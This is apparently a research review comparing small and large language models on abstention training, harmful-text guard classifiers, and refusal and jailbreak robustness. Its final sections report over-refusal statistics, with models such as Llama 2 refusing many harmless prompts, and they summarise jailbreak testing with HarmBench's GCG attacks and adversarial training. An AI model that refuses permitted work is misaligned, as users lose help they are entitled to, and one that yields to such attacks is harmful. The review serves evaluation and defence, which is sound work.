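Ordinary training encourages guessing because it penalizes a wrong answer no more than an abstention. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *KARL*. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, the model stopped abstaining altogether.

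R-Tuning, published in 2024, was an early attempt to correct this with supervised fine-tuning. The developer asks the model each training question, often many times, and checks the answers. The developer keeps the correct answer as the label for questions the model gets right, replaces it with "I don't know" for the rest, and then trains the model on both. The weakness is that the labels are based on what the model knew before this training, so they can become outdated as training changes which questions it can answer.

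Reinforcement learning can score the model's current answers instead. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, work out what this rewards. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and abstaining earns 0. The model should then abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. If abstaining earns *r* points instead, this threshold becomes (1 + *r*) ÷ 2, so a developer can make the model more cautious by raising *r* or less cautious by lowering it.

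In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of *r* on two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They trained the models on about 8,000 examples and tested them on about 100. The table gives results on medical exam questions with four possible answers and an "I don't know" option. Each model's cells list the percentages of questions it answered correctly, answered incorrectly and abstained on.

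| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Granite, 2B | Qwen, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Much of this follows from the expected rewards. A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining when the reward for it is −0.5, and neither model abstained. When the reward is 0.3, an answer needs a 65% chance of being right to match the reward for abstaining. Granite, which had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, learned to abstain on all of them.

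Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less accuracy when training rewards abstention. That would count against small specialists, since they would have to give up more correct answers to learn to say they do not know. But the evidence is thin, because the larger model, Qwen, has only 4 billion parameters, comes from a different developer and did better on these questions from the start. More of its answers would therefore have cleared any given threshold, whatever its size. Larger models usually know more, so they may well lose less accuracy in practice, but this experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of knowledge. Even Qwen lost many correct answers. At a reward of 0.3, its wrong answers fell by 17 points and its correct ones by about the same.

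Reinforcement learning also needs some abstentions to reward. On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of questions before training. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained, although its accuracy rose. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, this model abstained on 39% of the maths problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its correct answers fell from 46% to 35%. Relabelling only the questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, worked less well, with 21% correct and 34% wrong. The researchers attribute this to the model answering "I don't know" more often after that fine-tuning, about 60% of the time, and not recovering during reinforcement learning.

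### How KARL rewards abstention

Gao and colleagues found that TruthRL's fixed rewards could also train a model to stop answering. GRPO, the algorithm that trained FaithLens, compares a group of answers to the same question. Early in training, many of these groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. Abstaining earns the highest reward in those groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to answer. In some runs it ended up abstaining on every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, which left no difference between them for the model to learn from. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

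Their method, KARL, first checks whether any answer in the group is correct, and sets the rewards accordingly.

| Answers in the group | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| None correct | – | 1 | −1 |

If the model can sometimes answer a question correctly, abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer. If it never gets the question right, abstaining receives the full reward. The check of whether the model can answer happens during training, so the estimate of what it knows stays up to date.

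Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the rewards in the table, and the other half give a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, which encourages the model to try. In the second, all the questions use the rewards in the table. When Gao and colleagues used only the simple reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. When they used only the rewards in the table in both stages, the model was too cautious and answered 36.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.7% with the mixture.

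### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,200 items from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on other items from that set and on three datasets not used in this training: TriviaQA (easier general-knowledge questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice questions). The table shows the percentages of questions that Llama answered correctly and falsely; it abstained on the rest.

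| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 18.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 | 55.4 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 1.9 |
| RLKF | 28.7 / 40.6 | 57.6 / 19.2 | 43.3 / 29.1 | 54.9 / 39.9 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 |
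| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 10.9 |

On Natural Questions, KARL cut Llama's false answers by 38.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 4.0 points. It cut Qwen's false answers by 20.3 points, from 44.5% to 24.2%, and raised its accuracy by 3.3 points. These figures are shares of all questions, whereas AA-Omniscience divides false answers by the number of questions a model did not answer correctly. By that measure, Llama's hallucination rate would have fallen from about 90% to 29%, and Qwen's from about 58% to 33%.

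Most of the improvement carried over to the unfamiliar datasets. Llama's false answers fell by between 7 and 34 points, and its accuracy changed by less than 4 points. Qwen's false answers fell by 15.9 points on TriviaQA and 13.2 on BioASQ, but by only 0.6 on ARC-Challenge. The model seems to have learned something more general than which Natural Questions topics to avoid.

Methods that relied on fixed training data did worse. Llama answered 82% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly before R-Tuning but abstained on 88% of the dataset afterwards. RLKF, which uses responses collected in advance to train the model to prefer some over others, more than doubled Llama's false answers on the same dataset. It also raised Qwen's false answers on BioASQ from 35.0% to 57.7%.

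KARL's gain in accuracy is less impressive beside what other training can do for the same model. Rewarding only correct answers raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions to 56.3%. KARL's accuracy was 13.6 points lower than that, but its rate of false answers was also 27 points lower. TruthRL gave fewer false answers than KARL on all four datasets. One likely reason is that KARL punishes abstention on any question the model gets right even once in a group, which encourages guessing when a correct answer is possible but unlikely.

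The best choice therefore depends on how harmful a false answer is. On Natural Questions, KARL works best for Llama among the methods in the table if a false answer does about 0.5 to 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If a false answer does less harm than that, rewarding only correct answers works better, and if it does more, TruthRL works better. A company that provides medical information might reasonably choose the more cautious model.

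Models can also become too cautious on kinds of task they were not trained on. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, TruthRL lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, even though the training questions were about facts. KARL lowered it only to 62.5%.

### Can a small trained model match a much larger one?

Pan and colleagues compared an abstention-trained Llama-3.1-8B with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The commercial models had not received the same training, but their developers may have taught them to abstain in other ways. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues compared their models with much larger ones.

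Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, keeps TruthRL's rewards but adjusts how strongly each group of answers encourages abstention. It calculates *p*, the share of attempted answers that were correct, and adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of abstaining, which sets how much GRPO raises or lowers a response's probability. If one of eight answers is correct, four are wrong and three are abstentions, then *p* is 0.2 and the adjustment is 0.6. The researchers also tried changing the reward, but this weakened the training signal for correct answers on hard questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run.

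The comparison with commercial models uses AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones the model should abstain on. The table gives F1 for abstention, which is high when a model abstains on most of the questions it should and few of the answerable ones.

| Reason to abstain | TIAR, 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 95.8 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 84.4 |
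| Unclear intent | 87.5 | 87.9 | 86.0 | 97.0 |
| Out-of-date information | 68.4 | 75.2 | 48.8 | 32.8 |
| Missing context | 72.3 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 76.7 |
| False premise | 65.9 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 75.8 |
| Subjective question | 92.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 100.0 |

TIAR, the small model, scored highest in one of six categories, questions with unknown answers, though it was close to at least one commercial model in most of the others. Pan and colleagues take this lead as evidence that recognising the limits of knowledge does not require massive scale. The published percentages fit a test with just 23 questions with unknown answers, and with TIAR and Claude abstaining on all of them. TIAR's lead over Claude would then come from abstaining needlessly on two answerable questions instead of three. The other categories also appear to be small, with 14 to 56 questions that called for abstention.

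The small model's scores may not be due to its training, because the comparison leaves out the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, which might have done nearly as well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct graded answers in both training and testing, so TIAR may have learned to produce answers that this particular grader scores highly. Pan and colleagues' results also provide weaker evidence against fixed labels than Gao and colleagues' results do. When Pan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the base model, R-Tuning had the best abstention F1 of any method on out-of-date information and on false premises.

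Most of AbstentionBench also measures something different from factual hallucination. No model can give a good direct answer to a question with a false premise, however much it knows. But whether a model should abstain from a question such as which court decided an obscure case depends on whether that model knows the answer. AA-Omniscience tests whether models abstain when they don't know the answer, but a model can achieve a low hallucination rate there by rarely answering. A fair comparison would give the same answerable questions to a small model before and after abstention training and to a much larger model, and report correct and false answers as shares of all questions. None of these studies does that. Where Pan and colleagues report accuracy, knowledge still makes a large difference. On the false-premise dataset, TIAR correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that had a reference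 answer, while the commercial models correctly answered between 56.5% and 78.3%.

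## Classifying toxic and harmful text

Recognising a threat or an insult takes less factual knowledge than answering a question about biology, so a small model should be at less of a disadvantage on this task. Small guard models also have an advantage on the standard benchmarks, because their makers often train them on data from the same sources as the test. Most of the scores in this section come from tests where the guard has this advantage. Young (2025) found that the accuracy of one leading guard, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on prompts that came from no public benchmark.

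### Labelling text in one pass

Most guard models are decoders, which are models that generate text. A decoder processes text from left to right, so its computation for each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. It generates its verdict as text too, and each token requires another pass through the network.

An encoder writes nothing. It reads the whole text at once, using the words on both sides of each word, and a small classifier turns the result into scores. *GLiGuard* describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that works in five steps:

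1. The input starts with a list of tasks, such as deciding whether a prompt is safe, and the possible labels for each task. A special marker stands before every label. The text to judge comes after the list.
2. The encoder processes the labels and the text together. The marker before "violence" ends up with a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects both the text and the other labels.
3. A small network converts each marker's vector into a score.
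4. Where only one label can be right, the model picks the most probable. Where several can be right, as with categories of harm, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.5.
5. A fixed rule combines the answers. If the model calls a text safe but also assigns it a category of harm, the final verdict is "unsafe".

The rule in step 5 can add flags but not remove them. It raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 points on HarmBench, two datasets of harmful prompts. It lowered F1 by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also contains safe text. Average F1 across five prompt datasets rose by 0.7 points.

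The table compares GLiGuard with larger guards, all of which are decoders. The averages cover five prompt datasets and four response datasets, and the last two columns give separate results for two of the response datasets.

| Guard | Parameters | Prompts, average F1 | Responses, average F1 | Safe-RLHF | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 87.7 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 74.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 89.4 | 69.3 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
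| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | 88.7 | 84.1 | 70.5 | 92.1 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 88.0 | 82.4 | 64.2 | 94.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 82.5 | 70.8 | 42.5 | 88.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 69.6 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 83.0 |

On prompts, GLiGuard scores 1.7 points below the best guard model and well above the two largest. Its developers trained it on the training portion of WildGuardMix, so the WildGuardTest prompts resembled its training data in style. It scored 87.5 on them, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, whose developers created WildGuardMix.

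GLiGuard's second place on responses is less secure, because it depends on a 14-point lead on one dataset, Safe-RLHF. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for three of the same guards on a dataset also called Safe-RLHF, with 93.2 for Qwen3Guard, 92.3 for WildGuard and 86.3 for Llama Guard 4. On BeaverTails and XSTest, the two papers' scores for these guards differ by less than three points. The papers must have used different Safe-RLHF items or scored them differently, which may partly explain GLiGuard's lead there. On the other three response datasets, GLiGuard averages 82.1, while WildGuard and Qwen3Guard average about 88.5.

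GLiGuard's mistakes also suggest where a small encoder falls short. It flagged a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime and one about asking someone on a date as sexual content. In both cases it seems to have reacted to a word or topic and ignored the context. It also missed harmful requests embedded in long fictional stories. According to *GLiNER Guard*, which describes a different family of small encoders, larger decoders still classify responses and non-English text better.

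On one Nvidia A100 chip, GLiGuard classified a 64-token text in 26 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard-8B took 426. For 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. In batches of four, GLiGuard processed 133 texts a second and Qwen3Guard-8B processed 8.2. Size explains only part of the gap. The 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma took 85 milliseconds on the short text because it writes only "Yes" or "No", while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 421 because it writes a structured answer. The researchers ran the decoders on a general-purpose library, and software designed for serving many users would probably narrow the gap.

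A guard that writes out its reasoning first is slower still. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares guards made from the same base model with and without reasoning, at 1.24 billion and 3 billion parameters, and reports no measurable gain in accuracy. Reasoning changed the guard's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs and cost about 100 times as much to run. An encoder with 395 million parameters matched the 1.24-billion-parameter reasoning guard, and caught far more harmful text when both had to keep false alarms very low. These guards are small, so the result doesn't rule out that reasoning helps a larger model apply an unfamiliar policy.

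### How small a guard can be

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) describes an encoder with about 67 million parameters that seemed to outperform Llama Guard, which has 7 billion. The encoder used Sentence-BERT, a method that turns a text into a single vector. Training used groups of three texts, two from the same category and one from another, and moved the vectors of the matching pair closer together and the third away. A small neural network then learned to assign each vector to "safe" or to a category of harm.

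The training data were 8,637 examples from AEGIS, an Nvidia safety dataset, and the test used 1,037 other AEGIS examples. Unlike F1, AUPRC measures performance across all classification thresholds.

| Guard | Parameters | Trained on AEGIS | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT guard | 67M | Yes | 0.89 | 0.946 |
| Llama Guard | 7B | No | 0.62 | 0.930 |
| Llama Guard, tuned by Nvidia | 7B | Yes | 0.85 | 0.941 |
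| NeMo, tuned by Nvidia | 43B | Yes | 0.89 | not given |

The 27-point gap in F1 overstates how much worse the original Llama Guard was. Its AUPRC was almost as high as the small guard's, so it ranked texts by harmfulness nearly as well but used a different cutoff for calling them unsafe. Llama Guard was built for six risk categories, while AEGIS covers others too, including profanity and harassment. Because 61% of the test items were unsafe, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.76. Fine-tuning on AEGIS raised Llama Guard's F1 to 0.85, closing most of the gap.

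The remaining four-point difference may not be real either. Zheng and colleagues took the other models' scores from Nvidia's paper, which counted ambiguous texts as unsafe. They removed those texts from their own test, which probably made it easier. Even so, the small guard does about as well as models 100 or more times its size on a narrow kind of data, at a fraction of the cost.

### Fourteen guards on one test

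A much larger comparison also favours small guards, though some of its labels are odd. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe. About 85% of the texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web passages with toxicity scores from Perspective. The paper counted a passage as unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. The other texts came from three datasets and were all unsafe.

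The table shows eight of the guards. The last column follows from the published recall and precision.

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4B | 83.97% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% |
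| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. Qwen Guard comes first, but it flagged nearly half of the safe texts, too many for most products. Its lead also depends on the researchers' decision to count its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted that label as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have been 46.8%, the tenth-highest of the 14.

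The two largest guards flag less text, but this does not fully explain their low recall, because the smaller guards agreed better with the labels at similar false-alarm rates. If "controversial" were counted as safe, Qwen Guard would have flagged about 7% of safe texts, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard, but caught 46.8% of unsafe texts, compared with 24.9%. ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, flagged about as many safe texts as the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 but caught 45.5% of unsafe texts, compared with 33.3%.

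These labels are a doubtful standard for judging the guards. More than half of the RealToxicityPrompts passages scored within 0.1 of the cut-off, so a slightly different threshold would have changed their labels. Each score also averages a prompt with the text that followed it, whereas the guards apparently judged only the prompt. Perspective also gives high scores to rude language, which many guards are not instructed to flag. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of violent texts but only 12% of profane ones, while EthicalEye, an encoder with 270 million parameters, caught 19% of violent texts and 92% of profane ones. On the 103 HarmBench prompts, which are plain requests for harmful content, Llama Guard 4 caught 92%.

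The paper's own correlation between size and detection is slightly positive, at 0.21, although the paper describes the relation as inverse. With only 14 guards, that correlation could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that size is a poor guide to which guard will do best on a given dataset. How closely the guard's policy matches the dataset's definition of harm seems to matter much more.

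### Against general models

A company could use a general model to classify text instead of a guard, so deciding whether it needs a guard requires comparing the two. Artificial Analysis tested both in partnership with Nvidia. The test covers 7,232 prompts from three datasets and averages the three F1 scores with equal weight. The datasets are WildGuardTest, with 1,699 prompts; ToxicChat, with 5,083 real messages to a public chatbot, roughly 7% of them toxic; and XSTest, with 450 prompts that test over-refusal. The firm says it did the analysis independently, but several of the guards it tested are Nvidia's.

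The only general models in the test are gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which are far from the largest available. Their short prompt doesn't define harm, so they had to classify text without each dataset's criteria, while WildGuard was trained on WildGuardTest's companion training data. The test is therefore more useful for choosing among ready-made guards than for deciding between a guard and a well-prompted general model. Its main conclusion is that no guard is best for every product, because some catch more harm and others block fewer harmless messages.

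A test by OpenAI comes closer to isolating the effect of training, because it includes the same gpt-oss models before and after fine-tuning and appears to give them all the same policy for each dataset. Fine-tuning raised the 20-billion-parameter model's F1 by 4.0 points on ToxicChat, to 79.9%, and by 4.2 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset, to 82.9%. The 120-billion-parameter model gained slightly less and was no better than the smaller one after fine-tuning. The general gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0% on ToxicChat, about one point above the fine-tuned 20-billion-parameter model, and 79.8% on the moderation dataset, about three points below it. One point on ToxicChat amounts to a handful of prompts, and the moderation dataset reflects OpenAI's own policies.

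Yu and colleagues built SentGuard, a 4-billion-parameter guard that checks an answer sentence by sentence while another model is still writing it. They compared it with other guards and with two general frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, whose prompts had no worked examples. The table gives F1 scores on complete responses, excluding those from the researchers' own dataset, on which SentGuard scored 98.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 95.8.

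| Model | BeaverTails | Safe-RLHF | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 84.3 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 77.2 | 86.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 83.8 | 92.3 | 94.7 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
| SentGuard, 4B | 81.2 | 92.5 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 67.7 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 69.8 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
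| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 70.2 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 59.4 | 76.5 |

Three specialists beat GPT-5.5 by about three points, and GPT-5.5 beat the two Llama Guards by a wider margin. So a small guard can outperform a frontier model on these datasets, but the frontier model is a better choice than the weaker guards. Both general models have newer successors, and worked examples in the prompt might also improve the general models' results, as they did in hallucination detection.

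SentGuard has a clearer lead when it checks unfinished answers. A guard that rechecks an answer after each sentence has many chances to raise a false alarm. On BeaverTails, GPT-5.5 flagged 24.6% of safe responses at some point, compared with 7.9% for SentGuard. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged 88.7% of unsafe responses within two sentences, compared with 39.4% for GPT-5.5. Yu and colleagues had trained SentGuard on partial answers, with extra examples near the sentence where the harm begins. General training is unlikely to teach this narrow skill. But not all the specialists had such a low false-alarm rate. WildGuard, which was trained on complete answers, flagged 23.8% of the safe BeaverTails responses.

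The gap between specialists and general models used to look much wider. *GuardFormer*, a 2024 paper, reports that small classifiers beat GPT-4o by an average of 21 F1 points across public and new datasets. The tests differ too much to measure a trend, but a three-point lead over GPT-5.5 is more typical of recent results. Part of the specialists' lead on familiar data probably comes from learning each dataset's conventions, including its questionable ones. That is still an advantage for a company whose own rules match those conventions.

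### Toxicity in generated text

RealToxicityPrompts, which Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, began as a test of text-generating models. It contains about 100,000 passages from the web, each split into an opening and a continuation. A model continues the opening, and Perspective scores the result for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 and similar models could produce toxic text even after a harmless opening. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text reduced toxicity more than banning a list of offensive words did, but no method they tested removed it completely.

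In 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues showed that this kind of detoxification hurt GPT-2's ability to predict text in African American English, and text that mentions minority groups, more than its ability to predict other text. The toxicity datasets used for training often mark such language as toxic when it is harmless, so the models learned to avoid the dialect or the topic along with the abuse. Johannes Welbl and colleagues reported similar losses the same year. They also found that human raters often disagreed when Perspective gave a high toxicity score to text from a detoxified model. A lower score could therefore mean that the text was less abusive, or only that it contained fewer words that Perspective associates with abuse.

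The 14-guard comparison is another reason not to rely on one automatic rater. Perspective's scores supported at most 74% of any guard's flags on RealToxicityPrompts passages.

More recent tests use realistic conversations graded by a language model. OpenAI used this method in 2025 to check how the gpt-oss models behave in chat before and after training as policy classifiers. The table gives the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy, so higher is better.

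| Category | gpt-oss-20b | Safeguard version, 20B | gpt-oss-120b | Safeguard version, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 90.1% | 86.8% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Threatening hate | 82.9% | 79.7% | 89.8% | 82.8% |
| Threatening harassment | 81.9% | 77.8% | 83.2% | 76.7% |
| Extremism | 95.1% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 92.3% |

Training the safeguard models to recognise policy violations made them slightly more likely to write hateful or harassing text themselves. This matters little for their intended use, because OpenAI advises against using them for chat, but a specialist's skill at judging toxic text is no evidence that it will avoid writing it. The larger general model was clearly better than the smaller one only on threatening hate.

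The same training reduced bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions, which test for stereotyped guesses. The 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 79% to 91%, and the 120-billion-parameter model's rose from 87% to 93%. BBQ does not test dialect, so these results do not show whether either model treats African American English fairly.

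## Refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks

Training gpt-oss-safeguard to recognise harmful text did not make it less likely to write such text. A developer who wants refusals has to train the answering model to refuse, or add a separate model that blocks its harmful outputs. Either method can cause over-refusal, and attackers look for ways around both.

### How many refusals a model needs to see

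A small model can learn to refuse from very few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers. They used the combined data to fine-tune LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and a Falcon model with 7 billion. The safety examples came from questions that people had written to provoke an earlier model. GPT-3.5-turbo rephrased the questions as instructions and wrote safe replies, most of which were refusals.

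Without safety examples in its training data, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Automatic harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the training data. Other abilities barely changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

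Training with 2,000 safety examples also led to over-refusal, with the model giving overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Nor did the model learn a general rule to refuse harmful requests. When trained on safety examples phrased as questions instead of instructions, it obeyed harmful instructions more often.

Even the model trained without safety examples usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it argued for the same claim when told to. Like Ren and colleagues' results on ethics, this separates a model's knowledge from how it tends to behave. The model already has much of the knowledge it needs, which may explain why a few hundred examples are enough.

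Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests, not jailbreaks. They got similar results from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA but did not study how the number of examples needed changes with model size. Early success also does not guarantee lasting safety, because further training can weaken refusals.

### Why one refusal score is not enough

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures both refusal of unsafe prompts and over-refusal of harmless ones. It has 25 harmless prompts of each of ten types, including figures of speech, questions about violence in video games and questions about history. It also has unsafe counterparts that differ by a few words, so a model that reacts only to alarming words will get one of the pair wrong. The table counts full and partial refusals together. A system prompt is an instruction that the model receives before the user's message.

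| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B, original system prompt | 100% | 59.6% |
| Llama 2, 70B, no system prompt | 100% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral, 7B, safety system prompt | 96.5% | 18.8% |
| Mistral, 7B, no system prompt | 36.0% | 1.6% |

Llama 2 did best on unsafe prompts, with GPT-4 half a point behind, but with its original system prompt it also refused three in five harmless questions. The Mistral model with no system prompt did best on harmless prompts and fully answered almost two-thirds of the unsafe ones. Averaging each model's rates of correct response on the two sets would hide these opposite failures, because Llama 2 with its original prompt would score 70% and Mistral without one 67%.

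Llama 2 has ten times as many parameters as Mistral but refused far more harmless prompts. Röttger and colleagues suggest that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during its safety training, so it learned to refuse prompts because they contained those words. A safety system prompt alone raised Mistral's refusal rate on unsafe prompts by 60 percentage points. A fair test of refusal training should therefore include the same model without that training but with a safety prompt.

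*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. Its own benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts that sound risky, in ten categories. A language model with few restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. The benchmark also includes about 600 harmful prompts, which models should refuse.

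| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 87.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 69.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 31.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen1.5, 7B | 39.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen1.5, 72B | 46.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 version | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.7% | 3.5% |

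Across 32 models, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the models differ mostly in how cautious they are. The larger Llama 3 and 3.1 models refused fewer prompts of both kinds than the smaller ones, while the larger Qwen model refused more of both. Size seems to have no consistent effect on caution, and these comparisons give little evidence that larger models are better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

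Some models avoid the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. GPT-4 Turbo refused as many harmless prompts as GPT-3.5 Turbo but answered less than a tenth as many harmful ones. OpenAI does not disclose the models' sizes or the details of their training, so it is unclear which was responsible. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are the same size, so the differences between them must come from training. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, refusals of harmless prompts fell by 38 points while answers to harmful ones rose by 4.

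The hard subset exaggerates ordinary over-refusal, and it may be unfair to large models because its prompts were chosen partly based on those models' refusals. On the full set of 80,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 13.9% and the 7-billion-parameter version 16.5%, the reverse of their order on the hard subset. Some of the prompts may also deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful, which would be about 1,450 in the full set. Such prompts are especially likely to end up in a subset chosen because models refused them.

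### Size and training under attack

A model that refuses a plain request may still answer a disguised one. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tested 33 models and defences against 18 attack methods, using 510 harmful behaviours. For most behaviours, an attack counts as successful if the model tries to comply, even if it does so badly, so a model doesn't look safe merely because it is incompetent.

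Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Robustness varied widely between families, so they concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. The exception was attacks meant to elicit copyrighted text, which succeed only if the model reproduces that text. The largest models did so more often, probably because the smaller ones could not.

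Mazeika and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to resist attacks. Their method, R2D2, uses adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to respond correctly. R2D2 used the optimised text strings of the GCG attack and kept updating them as the model changed. The training also included ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other skills. It took 16 hours on eight A100 chips.

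The GCG attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 30.2% against the 13-billion-parameter version. Targeted training gave a small model a large advantage over one nearly twice its size, but mainly against the attack used in training. R2D2 helped less against unfamiliar methods, including those in which another language model refines the request. Both Llama 2 models were more robust on average across a wider set of attacks.

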